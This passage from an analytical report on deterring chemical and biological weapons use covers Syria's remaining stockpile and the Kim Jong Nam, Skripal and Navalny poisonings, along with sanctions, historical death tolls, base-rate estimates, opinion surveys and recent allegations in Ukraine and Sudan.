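A timetable will be hard to write because nobody knows how much is left. Nineteen of the original 26 questions are still open, and OPCW experts think that up to 100 places may need a visit. The Syrian foreign minister blames mines, damaged buildings and records that the old government hid or destroyed. Syria also says that Israeli air strikes have interrupted the work and endangered inspectors. Defence24 notes that no one has independently confirmed how much the strikes have delayed the work, but a strike on a depot can destroy evidence of what it held.

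Prosecutions have begun too. In October 2026 the foreign minister said that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody over the chemical attacks and appearing before a specialised court, according to UA.News' *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks* (2026). Assad fled to Russia, and on 1 December a Damascus court declared him a fugitive in a separate trial for crimes including murder and torture. The charges listed in Shafaq News' *Syrian court resumes trial of Al-Assad, former officials* do not mention chemical weapons. This is roughly what Hollyer and Rosendorff's argument predicts, since the courts could act only after Assad had lost power, and even then he was out of their reach.

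### How much the pressure achieved

The 2013 deal removed most of the chemical weapons Syria is known to have had. Its value became clearer in 2024, when Assad's army collapsed within two weeks and abandoned its bases. If the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals removed under the deal had still been there, anyone could have taken some. Inspectors are now searching for what remains, which is probably a much smaller amount but may still be dangerous.

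The threat of air strikes probably made Assad give up something he wanted to keep. He seems to have valued sarin, since he hid some in 2013 and used it in 2017, yet he surrendered most of it. His use of chlorine fits better with the sceptical view that he gave up only what he could spare, because he was already using it as a substitute before the last declared chemicals had left the country.

The outcomes also fit the view of Knopf and his co-authors that threats work better when the target can safely comply. Assad could avoid an attack in 2013 by handing over chemicals and in 2017 by not using sarin again, and neither concession threatened his hold on power. Reassurance did not prevent his air force from using sarin at Khan Shaykhoun, perhaps because no threat came with it. Five days before that attack, the American ambassador to the UN had said publicly that removing Assad was no longer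 a priority, which gave him less reason to fear for his survival.

Outside governments therefore had most success when they threatened force over a specific act, but Assad's forces kept finding acts that the threats did not clearly cover. They began with small attacks in December 2012, moved to chlorine in 2014, and used it for four years before any government responded with missiles. The threats never covered explosives, and Schneider and Luetkefend stress that gas was not the main way the government killed civilians. During the siege of Eastern Ghouta, it fired more than 23,000 other projectiles.

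## Whether poisonings that can be denied escape deterrence

Assad's forces learned that small chemical attacks seldom brought missile strikes. Poisoning one person is a smaller attack still, and a government can send a few agents under false names and then deny involvement. Those who doubt that states show restraint expect uncertainty about the culprit to delay and weaken any penalty, so that the poisonings continue.

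Other governments blame North Korea for one poisoning since 2017 and Russia for three. North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia is a member, and the treaty bans using chemical weapons for murder in peacetime as well as for attacks in war.

### Kim Jong Nam

On 13 February 2017 two women attacked Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. The women, an Indonesian and a Vietnamese, said men had paid them to take part in what they thought was a television prank. Malaysian police named as the organisers four North Koreans, who had all flown out of the country on the day of the attack.

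North Korea claimed that the man had died of a heart attack and accused Malaysia of plotting with its enemies. Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador. North Korea then stopped Malaysians from leaving the country. To get them home, Malaysia handed over the body and let North Koreans wanted for questioning leave. In 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both women, one of whom pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and no North Korean has stood trial.

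Early in 2018 the United States formally blamed the North Korean government for the poisoning and imposed sanctions, which added little to the heavy ones already in force. Three months later President Trump met Kim Jong Un to discuss nuclear weapons. As with Iraq in the 1980s, the governments that could have punished the attack cared more about other goals. Doubt about the facts does not explain the mild response, because Malaysia had identified the poison within two weeks.

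### Sergei Skripal and Dawn Sturgess

Sergei Skripal was once an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason, and in 2010 Russia pardoned him and let him go to Britain in a prisoner exchange. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury, the English city where he lived. Someone had poisoned them with Novichok, a nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. Both survived, as did Nick Bailey, a police detective who was also poisoned.

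Nearly four months later, in Amesbury, seven miles away, Charlie Rowley gave his partner Dawn Sturgess what he thought was a bottle of perfume. It contained Novichok. Sturgess, a 44-year-old mother of three with no connection to Skripal, died on 8 July. Rowley also fell ill and has never fully recovered.

*Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) gives the fullest official account of any of these poisonings. The government turned the inquest into her death into a public inquiry because an English coroner cannot take secret evidence into account. Lord Hughes, a retired judge of Britain's Supreme Court, heard 40 witnesses in public and then held several days of closed hearings. He writes that he is "sure" of a fact when he considers it proved beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in a criminal trial. His other findings are at least more likely than not.

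Hughes is sure that three GRU officers, travelling as Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov, flew to London on 2 March to kill Skripal. Petrov and Boshirov inspected the area around his house on Saturday, returned on Sunday to put Novichok on his front door handle, and flew home that night. They later told the Russian television channel RT that they had come as tourists, but they had gone four times to a residential district in the opposite direction from the city centre.

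The history of the bottle is much less clear. Rowley often searched bins for things to sell, and he gave the police several incompatible accounts of where he had found it. Salisbury's rubbish collectors emptied the bins at least once a week, so the bottle is unlikely to have lain in one until June. Hughes thinks Rowley probably picked it up within a few days of the attack and kept it. Hughes is sure that Petrov and Boshirov left it behind, because the poison in both places came from the same batch and nobody else had a plausible reason to have it.

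He calls this "astonishingly reckless", and the door handle was dangerous too. The attackers knew that Yulia was staying in the house. A neighbour could have touched the handle, or a paramedic if the Skripals had collapsed at home.

### Who gave the order

Hughes considers whether GRU officers acted on their own, since some might have wanted revenge on Skripal for betraying their service. He rejects this for three reasons. Russia probably restricts access to Novichok tightly. Junior officers were unlikely to overturn the state's decision to release Skripal, which came with a presidential pardon. And the Russian state is heavily bureaucratic, according to Jonathan Allen, a senior Foreign Office official, so an operation that could bring international penalties would need approval from the top.

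Hughes is sure that someone at a very high level authorised the attack. He writes only that he has "concluded" that President Vladimir Putin must have approved it, and by his own rule that word may mean a lower standard of proof. In the published argument, he infers Putin's approval from how Russia is governed and cites no record of an order.

Part of the evidence is secret. The closed section of the report deals with responsibility for the attack, Skripal's security and the type of Novichok. On responsibility, Hughes considers the open evidence "more than enough" to show that the three Russians did it. Two of his other findings lean more on the closed section:

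- **Russia's motive.** He thinks the most likely purpose was a public demonstration of Russian power, and writes that he discusses this in more detail in the closed section. Elsewhere he allows that Russia may instead have believed Skripal was telling Western intelligence more than it had expected.
- **Britain's management of Skripal.** He finds that officials should have made regular written assessments of the risk to him. The officials who had taken those decisions gave evidence only in private.

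He states that nothing in the open report contradicts the closed evidence that he accepted. Readers have to take his word for that.

British officials had thought Russia was unlikely to kill Skripal, whom it had pardoned and exchanged. Hughes judges that this was reasonable at the time, though it turned out to be wrong. The officials were relying on a small version of the restraint claim, inferring from Russia's apparent interests that it would hold back. Skripal would have been hard to protect in any case. He had turned down security cameras and a new name because he wanted a normal life, and Hughes thinks only a new identity and no further contact with his family would have prevented the attack. Deterrence by denial can do very little for a state's target who lives openly, so he has to rely on the state's fear of punishment.

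### The two poisonings of Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny, Putin's most prominent critic, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia, to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The plane diverted to Omsk, and his family and supporters got him to a hospital in Berlin. Germany announced on 2 September that he had been poisoned with Novichok, and laboratories working for the OPCW supported the finding. In December the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records to name a team from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that had followed him for years.

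Two UN human rights experts concluded in 2021 that Russia was responsible for the poisoning. The European Court of Human Rights later held that Russia had failed to investigate it properly, but did not rule on who was responsible. Hughes also makes no finding on this case, which was outside his inquiry.

Police arrested Navalny at the airport when he returned to Russia in January 2021. He died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. In 2026 Britain's Foreign Office (FCDO) published the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands*, in which the five governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin from South American poison dart frogs that does not occur naturally in Russia. They consider it "highly likely" that poisoning caused his death, and they point out that a state has every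 opportunity to poison its own prisoner.

If epibatidine killed him, the case against the Russian state is very strong, because few others could have reached him. But the public has only the five governments' word for the laboratory results. The governments did not explain in their statement who took the samples or how they left Russia. Agreement among five governments makes a laboratory error less likely, but it does not rule out tampering before the samples reached them.

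The Council of the EU later added evidence in its *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544 concerning restrictive measures* (2026), which names six Russian researchers who had worked on epibatidine, most of them at the Signal Scientific Centre, a state institute. The Council infers from their research and publications that they were developing a chemical weapon. Publication alone is weak evidence, since one of the six had written about possible medical uses, and weapons developers do not usually publish their work. But the research does show that Russian state laboratories knew the substance well, which matters more because the same rare toxin was found in the body of a man who died in a Russian prison.

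### Russia's denials and its argument about toxins

Russia denies all three poisonings. In October 2018 Putin called Skripal a traitor and a scumbag, and said it was nonsense that Russia would go about poisoning homeless people. GDN Online reported that when Hughes published his findings, the Russian embassy in London rejected what it called "baseless and senseless accusations" and accused Britain of trying to disrupt peace talks over Ukraine.

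Russia complained that other countries would not let it examine the samples from Salisbury or from the 2020 poisoning of Navalny. However, laboratories chosen by the OPCW confirmed the results in both cases, so the findings did not depend only on the accusers' own tests. Russian doctors had also treated Navalny in Omsk, and Russia maintains that their tests found no toxic substance. That leaves it with no explanation for why a man of 44 suddenly fell into a coma. Russia took no part in the Sturgess inquiry, so Hughes examined for himself the theory that Britain had staged the Salisbury attack to discredit Moscow. He rejected it because British plotters would have had no reason to leave a bottle of nerve agent where it could kill members of the British public.

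Russia has also argued in the epibatidine case that toxins fall outside the CWC. The treaty's text contradicts this. Its definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose and makes no exception for natural poisons, and its lists of controlled chemicals include two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. Epibatidine is not on the lists, but the lists only determine what members must declare and what inspectors must routinely check. The BWC bans toxin weapons as well, and the five governments accuse Russia of breaking both treaties.

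Russia would gain a good deal if other states accepted its argument that the poison falls under the BWC, because it could veto an investigation under that treaty but not one under the CWC. The argument is also odd coming from a government that maintains Navalny died naturally, because if he did, it would not matter which treaty covered the poison.

### What the poisonings cost Russia

Russia has paid a price for these poisonings, though most of it fell on individuals:

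- In 2018, 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats over Salisbury, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). Russia expelled Western diplomats in return. British prosecutors charged the three GRU men, but Russia refuses to extradite them.
- In October 2020 the EU froze the assets of six officials and one organisation over the attack on Navalny, and banned the officials from entering, as described in EUbusiness' *EU imposes sanctions on Russian officials for Navalny poisoning*. Britain took similar measures. They covered GosNIIOKhT, a state chemical institute in Moscow.
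- In August 2021 Britain added seven Russians linked to the same attack, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.
- In December 2025, after the inquiry reported, Britain sanctioned the entire GRU, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Novichok victims family call for change as they criticise inquiry report* (2025), and summoned the Russian ambassador.
- In June 2026 the EU listed 15 people and one organisation over Navalny's poisoning and death. The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted* (2026) reports that they included judges, prosecutors and medical staff.
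- On 3 July 2026 the EU sanctioned the six epibatidine researchers. Pala (2026), in *EU imposes sanctions on 6 Russians linked to Navalny poisoning case*, puts the total on its chemical weapons list at 31 people and six organisations.
- On 6 July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven people and two institutes, including Signal and its director.

The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said in July that Britain aimed to "deter further use", according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*. It is hard to see how the sanctions would do that. A travel ban means little to a military chemist who was unlikely to visit Europe, and even less to the person who orders a killing. Britain had also already sanctioned more than 3,400 people and organisations over the war in Ukraine, so adding nine more hardly changed Russia's position.

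The expulsions of 2018 over the Salisbury poisoning were a much heavier penalty than Russia faced after its agents murdered the defector Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006 with a radioactive poison. Britain expelled four diplomats over that murder, and no other country joined in. Nearly 40 times as many were expelled over Salisbury, and some of them were probably spies whom Russia needed. Yet someone poisoned Navalny with Novichok less than two and a half years after Salisbury.

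The norm against chemical weapons seems to have made other governments punish Salisbury more harshly than they would have punished a shooting. In August 2019 a Russian agent shot a Chechen exile dead in a Berlin park, and a German court later found that the Russian state had ordered the killing. Germany expelled four diplomats in all. The cases differ in other ways, however, since no passer-by died in Berlin.

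### Whether the penalties deterred anything

The penalties did not end the poisonings attributed to Russia, but they may have prevented some. Nobody knows how many killings Russian officials considered and dropped after 2018, and three poisonings in six years are too few to show whether the rate went up or down.

What did change was where they happened. No government has confirmed another Russian nerve agent attack on foreign soil since Salisbury, and both attacks on Navalny took place inside Russia. This is what one would expect if the expulsions had made attacks abroad too expensive. It is also what one would expect if Russia simply wanted to kill Navalny, who lived in Russia. The expulsions may have worked in yet another way, by removing intelligence officers who could have helped with the next attack, which would be deterrence by denial as much as by punishment. (Britain has also sanctioned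 Russian forces over alleged chemical attacks on the battlefield in Ukraine, as OCCRP's *UK Sanctions Russia for Alleged Chemical Weapons Attacks in Ukraine* reports.)

The 2020 sanctions on GosNIIOKhT may have failed, since in 2026 the EU sanctioned one of its analysts for research on epibatidine and Britain sanctioned one of its directors. But neither announcement dates the research, which may have been done before the 2020 sanctions.

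### How much deniability mattered

Governments punished Russia within weeks of the Salisbury poisoning and imposed sanctions about two months after the 2020 poisoning, so deniability did not protect it for long in either case. Hughes argues that it was never meant to in Salisbury. Professionals could probably have made the attack look like an accident, he writes, whereas doctors were almost certain to discover a nerve agent. He infers that Russia accepted that it would probably be blamed. On this view, the attack was partly a message to other potential traitors, who would understand it only if they guessed who had sent it. Denial then had the narrower purpose of giving friendly governments an excuse to do nothing.

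If Hughes is right, Russia expected exposure and went ahead because it thought the penalty bearable, so better attribution would not have deterred the attack. On that account, deterrence failed because the penalty was too small, and perhaps also because Russia underestimated it, since few people in Moscow can have expected 28 countries to join in. The taboo may even have helped the attackers, because a nerve agent frightens people more than a gun does. Hollyer and Rosendorff made a similar point about rulers who use gas to show that they will never compromise.

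Navalny's death fits the sceptics' prediction much better. Western governments blamed Putin at once and punished prison officials within days, but they were responding to a death in custody. The first sanctions specifically for fatally poisoning him came more than two years later, delayed by doubt about the cause of death. By then, Western governments had already imposed most of the sanctions that could have hurt Russia in response to the war in Ukraine.

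Navalny's death nearly passed for a natural one, and other poisonings may have gone undetected. The known cases probably make state poisoners look more brazen than they are, because outsiders learn of a poisoning only when the poisoner is careless, wants them to know, or is unlucky.

### Contempt for the ban, or a limit that held

These cases can be read as showing contempt for the ban on chemical weapons and for bystanders. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, GRU officers took a nerve agent to Salisbury. North Korea's agents chose a crowded airport terminal for their attack. And if Hughes is right that Russia could have killed Skripal more quietly, somebody decided that sending a message was worth the risk to bystanders.

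Poisoning the door handle was part of the plan, so whoever approved it accepted that the poison might reach Yulia or a visitor. The abandoned bottle is weaker evidence that the planners accepted a risk to others, because nobody has shown that anyone in Moscow decided to abandon it. Hughes suggests that the two agents either had no plan for taking the leftover poison home or had to change it. Their superiors are still to blame for sending them with it, and Hughes holds everyone involved morally responsible for Sturgess's death. But Sturgess, the only person who died in England, may have been killed by a blunder, which would make her death partly a failure of control, like the leak at Sverdlovsk.

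Both governments had poisons that could have killed many people, and each time they chose one victim. This is weak evidence that a threshold against mass killing held, because a government that wants one man dead will pick one target whether or not it objects to killing a thousand people. Its choice would show restraint only if it also had something to gain from killing the thousand, as armies in the Second World War thought they had from using gas. Russia had no evident reason to poison the population of Salisbury.

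The bottle could have blurred the distinction. Hughes writes that even a small quantity of Novichok could kill many thousands. That describes its toxicity, and a bottle left in a public place would more probably have killed whoever opened it and perhaps some of those who came to help. But an attack that kills hundreds of people counts as mass-casualty use even if the attacker meant to kill only one, so a government can cross that threshold through carelessness.

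The later Russian poisonings put fewer people at risk, moving from the doorstep of a house in an English city to a prison. Three cases prove little, but they don't support the idea that governments that get away with assassinations go on to massacres. They are better evidence of capability, since a state that poisons its enemies must keep the laboratories, chemists and agents to do it. The five governments suspect that Russia also kept some of the chemical weapons it was supposed to have destroyed.

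These penalties also don't establish how governments would respond to a mass attack. They followed the accidental killing of one British woman and the deliberate killing of a Russian dissident. The response to thousands of deaths in a NATO country would presumably be far more severe, and Russian leaders presumably know that. But its severity would depend heavily on whether the deaths looked like an attack. The Salisbury poisoning did within hours, but an outbreak of disease might not. In that respect it would be more like Navalny's death in prison, where governments took two years to name the poison even though they already had a suspect, the Russian state, which controlled the building.

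## How often states and non-state groups have killed with these weapons

Halabja, Ghouta and Salisbury are widely known because of the chemical attacks there. Few people have heard of Albania's chemical weapons, which the country destroyed in 2007 without ever having used them. A list of famous cases therefore overstates how often states use these weapons. A sound estimate also has to count the states that had them and didn't use them.

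### How many states had the weapons

W. Seth Carus's survey, the best count of biological weapons programmes, lists 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had one in the century after 1915. The number active at the same time ranged from zero in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990. Some were tiny. Rhodesia, the white-minority-ruled state that became Zimbabwe, seems to have relied on one scientist and perhaps a technician.

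Few of the 23 are known to have attacked anyone with germs. Slides from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), an American defence research centre, list covert German operations in the First World War, "substantial attacks" by Japan on China in the Second, some clandestine use against Germany in Europe, and very little since 1945. Frischknecht estimates in *The History of Biological Warfare* that germs and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mostly in Japan's attacks on China.

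These counts could be too high or too low. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, warns that some supposed attacks never took place or are supported only by poor evidence. A small attack with a disease already found in the area could also be mistaken for a natural outbreak and go uncounted.

The most reliable list of countries that have had chemical weapons is the eight that have declared stockpiles to the OPCW: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Two of them, Iraq and Syria, have killed hundreds of people at a time with gas. Two in eight is probably too high as a general rate, because the list leaves out countries such as Britain that gave up their gas long before the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also leaves out Egypt, which never joined the treaty. Egyptian aircraft bombed villages in Yemen with gas in the 1960s, according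 to Red Cross doctors who examined the victims, though Egypt denied it.

Nobody has a reliable total of the states that have had chemical weapons since 1945. Biejan Poor Toulabi showed that governments and researchers have often accused countries of programmes that did not exist. One can say only that a minority of the states with chemical weapons, though not a tiny one, have used them for mass killing.

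### Deaths caused by states and by non-state groups

The deadliest non-state user of these weapons was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. In June 1994 its members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, or 14 counting a victim who died in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, though many were frightened rather than badly poisoned. The cult also tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but is not known to have harmed anyone with either.

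In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence was not enough on its own to settle it. If the FBI was right, a government had trained the killer and given him access to the spores, though he was not acting on its behalf.

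Islamic State used chlorine and mustard gas dozens of times in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. These attacks injured many people but caused few confirmed deaths.

| Attacker | Attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Germ attacks on China, Second World War | Probably tens of thousands |
| Iraq | Halabja, 1988 | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Syria | Ghouta, 2013 | At least 1,144 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994–95 | About 22 |
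| Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI | Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 |
| Islamic State | Iraq and Syria, 2014–17 | Few confirmed |

States have killed far more people with these weapons than non-state groups have. The attack on Ghouta alone killed about forty times as many people as Aum's two sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined.

States' lead in deaths depends on gas and on Japan's wartime germ attacks. Since 1945, states and non-state groups have both caused very few confirmed deaths with germs, and the five from the anthrax letters are a noticeable share of the total, so there are almost no modern cases for comparing how states and terrorists use biological weapons.

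### Willingness and capability

The death tolls are weak evidence of who is more willing to kill. Aum wanted to kill thousands. It had plenty of money, university-trained scientists and several years with little police interference, but it killed about 22 people with sarin. Syria's army had a state's stockpile and rockets to fire it with. The attackers' capabilities probably explain more of the difference between Tokyo and Ghouta than their intentions do.

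Differences in capability can greatly distort a comparison of death tolls. Suppose 20 states could each kill 1,000 people with gas, and two of them do, killing 2,000 in total. Suppose also that 100 terrorist groups want to do the same, but only one manages an attack, which kills 20. States would then have killed 100 times as many people, although 18 of the 20 held back and none of the terrorist groups did. If every group had a state's weapons, the groups would kill 100,000 people and the states would still kill 2,000.

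The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction finds "relatively little evidence" that terrorists have been interested in biological agents. Guns and bombs are familiar and reliable, and a group that depends on popular support may worry about disgusting its supporters. So the average terrorist group may be no keener on these weapons than the average dictator. The worry is a few unusual groups, such as Aum, whose beliefs made mass death attractive.

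Aum and Islamic State both used gas once they could make it, but the apparent willingness of capable groups is at least partly a result of how they are discovered. Outsiders usually find out that a group can make gas because it has used some. A group that learned to make gas and decided not to use it would probably never appear in the data, whereas historians can find an unused government programme through archives or defectors. The samples of states and non-state groups are therefore biased in different ways.

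A better reason to expect these groups to be harder to deter is that they may have less to lose than a state. By the time Islamic State was using mustard gas, an American-led coalition was already trying to destroy it, so there was little left to threaten it with. Aum's leaders expected an apocalypse anyway. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, still had power to lose in 1991, and he did not use his gas against the enemies who could have overthrown him.

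### What a clean record can prove

Setting Japan aside for now, no state has carried out a confirmed mass-casualty biological attack. To illustrate what follows from this, suppose ten states each had a biological weapons programme for 15 years. That would make 150 "state-years" without such an attack.

The yearly risk could still be above zero after 150 quiet years. If each state has the same chance *p* of attacking in any year, the chance of 150 quiet years is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. With *p* at 2 per cent, that is about 5 per cent, and a higher *p* would make such a record less likely. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the same figure. When something has not happened in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/150, or 2 per cent.

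At the upper bound of 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack by ten such states within a decade is about 87 per cent. Ten states over ten years make 100 more state-years, and the chance of no attack in any of them is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent.

The 87 per cent figure is based on the highest rate that the record doesn't clearly rule out, so it is not a forecast. We would also expect 150 quiet years if the risk were one in a million. If we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the record implies about a 40 per cent chance of an attack in the next 100 years. Another standard starting assumption gives about 22 per cent. The answer depends this much on the starting assumption because the record doesn't contain much information about the risk.

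Waiting would not help either, because the ten states would have to go about 285 years without an attack (2,850 state-years) to bring the upper bound for the decade down from 87 per cent to 10 per cent.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that are probably false:

- **Every state-year is alike.** Rhodesia's lone scientist counts for as much as Biopreparat. Filippa Lentzos, in her UN study, named only the United States and the Soviet Union as known to have had the means to cause mass casualties. If they had such weapons for 60 years between them (another invented figure), the upper bound rises to 5 per cent a year.
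- **States decide independently.** If the fear of nuclear war restrained several of them at once, then 150 state-years amount to far fewer separate tests, and one crisis could end the restraint everywhere.
- **Outsiders would have noticed an attack.** They would probably notice thousands of sudden deaths, but they might not recognise a failed attempt, which counts as mass-casualty use if the attacker meant to kill hundreds.
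- **The future will resemble the past.** Better weapons or weaker alliances would change the rate.

Including wartime Japan changes the result more than any of these. Adding it as an eleventh state with its own 15 years brings the total to 165 state-years. Japan attacked Chinese cities with disease in 1940, 1941 and 1942, which can be counted as one campaign or as three years with attacks.

| What one counts | Best estimate per state-year | Upper bound per state-year | Chance of an attack by ten states in ten years, best estimate | The same, at the upper bound |
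|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Japan: 0 attacks in 150 | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 87% |
| Japan as one campaign: 1 in 165 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 46% | 95% |
| Japan as three years of attacks: 3 in 165 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 84% | 99% |

Japan is the one known case of mass killing, so a researcher who excludes it because the circumstances were special should check whether they could recur. The case for excluding it is reasonable, since Japan had not joined the Geneva Protocol, the BWC did not exist, and China could not retaliate in kind. But many countries today still could not retaliate against a biological attack.

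These figures give little support to either side. A record this short with no mass killing is consistent with strong restraint, but also with a risk that most people would find intolerable. Gas has no such record, since Iraq and Syria have already used it for mass killing.

### Who would approve of a chemical strike

Counting attacks cannot show why states hold back, but survey experiments can at least test whether people object to gas itself, as a taboo would imply, or only to its effects.

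In *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes*, Smetana and Vranka (2021) report two experiments in which the public was more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear or conventional ones. In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) describe a larger test in which they asked 2,350 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine that the two countries were fighting North Korea. The invasion was going slowly and many people were dying. To rule out fear of retaliation, the researchers told participants that American aircraft had already destroyed North Korea's nuclear and chemical weapons.

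Each person then read about one proposed strike, chosen at random. Among the 2,138 people who passed the attention checks, 43 per cent of those who read about ordinary bombing approved of it, compared with 21 per cent for a nuclear strike and 14 per cent for a chemical one. Approval was higher for the nuclear strike than for the chemical one even though people expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians.

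People may object to chemical weapons partly because they don't think of their own country as the sort that uses them. In a follow-up survey of 596 people, most respondents thought chemical and nuclear weapons equally immoral, but they were much more likely to connect chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states". Sixty per cent associated nuclear weapons more with modern, powerful countries, while only 6 per cent associated chemical weapons more with them.

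The ranking of gas below nuclear weapons is uncertain, because nuclear strikes came last in the American survey by Allison and colleagues, though the gap between nuclear and chemical weapons was small compared with the gap between either and ordinary bombs. The two studies also differ on how much deaths mattered. In the Korean scenario, approval was almost the same whether the strike would kill 25,000 civilians or 160,000, whereas casualties mattered more than anything else to the respondents of Allison and colleagues. The designs may explain this, because someone who reads about one strike has nothing to compare the number with, while Allison and colleagues had people choose between the two strikes in each of ten pairs.

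Both studies found people more reluctant to use gas than ordinary bombs. In the Korean scenario, the enemy could no longer respond in kind, so fear of retaliation cannot explain this reluctance. This is evidence of a norm against using gas, at least among members of the public in two democracies who answered online questions about a hypothetical war. The Korean study did not vary how useful the strike would be, so it can't show how much military advantage people would give up to avoid using gas.

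Politicians may be more reluctant than voters to use nuclear or chemical weapons. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) found that British members of parliament were significantly more averse than citizens to a hypothetical strike with either weapon. In another experiment, which Smetana led, public support for a nuclear strike influenced the views of British parliamentarians and of American and British officials. So in a democracy, public opinion could restrain a government or encourage it to strike. None of this research is evidence about rulers like Saddam or Assad, who did not need anyone's approval.

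### Tear gas in Ukraine

Most of the recent accusations are about attacks that kill few people or none. In Ukraine, the best evidence is for the use of CS, a tear gas that many police forces use. The CWC allows it for policing but forbids it as a method of warfare. One reason is that an army can use it to drive soldiers out of cover and then shoot them. Another is that soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from a deadlier agent, and may retaliate with one.

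The OPCW has found the tear gas CS on the Ukrainian front three times. In November 2024, it reported that two laboratories, working separately, had identified CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a trench (OPCW, 2024). In February 2025, it reported the same for grenades, soil and plants from other sites (OPCW, 2025), and according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, CS was found in all three incidents investigators examined. A third investigation found CS in seven samples (OPCW, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out*, 2025), including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

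None of these findings establishes who used the CS. The OPCW went at Ukraine's request to give technical help, and Ukraine supplied the samples. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and that Russia says it no longer has a chemical arsenal. Even if that is true, Russia could still have CS, which a country may keep for its police without declaring it as a weapon. The grenades came from dugouts and trenches on the Ukrainian side, so Russian use is by far the most likely explanation, although laboratory tests cannot rule out that someone planted them.

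Other charges go further but have less public evidence behind them. *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*, from the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, gives Ukraine's count of more than 12,500 incidents, which no outside body has confirmed. The United States determined in 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* describes that finding and adds that a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers. His claim is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to help Ukraine's case, though he may have exaggerated.

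### Chlorine in Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. On 22 May 2025 the US State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before. *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025) sets out the decision and the sanctions that would follow, which restricted American exports and credit. According to JusticeInfo's *Accusations of chemical weapons in Sudan*, the US did not say where or when the attacks happened, and Sudan dismissed the charge as "baseless" and "political blackmail".

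*Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster France 24, which found strong evidence that the army had dropped barrels of chlorine near the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 5 and 13 September 2024. The Rapid Support Forces held the refinery, and only the army had the aircraft for such an attack. France 24 traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, which said the Sudanese buyer had promised to use it only to treat drinking water. Sudan does need chlorine for that, since about 17 million of its people lack safe water.

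Former OPCW officials then interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that two of them described barrel-like objects falling from a military aircraft over the refinery, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The former officials found the accounts credible and consistent, but did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon and could not identify the substance for certain. They call the case very strong but circumstantial in Harding's *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (2026).

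Some of the other evidence comes from people who may have a stake in the war. allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* explains that The New York Times and The Washington Post based their September 2026 reports on files from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency. The files point to an organised effort by Sudanese officers to develop chlorine weapons. The files may well be genuine, but governments in the region have taken sides in the war, and the agency could choose which files to leak.

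Sudan's own investigation is even less conclusive. A government committee said in an interim finding that it had identified no evidence for the allegations "in the locations examined" (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan also says that it invited American experts to come and look, and that Washington never answered. The United States says Sudan should let in the OPCW, and it imposed more sanctions in July 2026.

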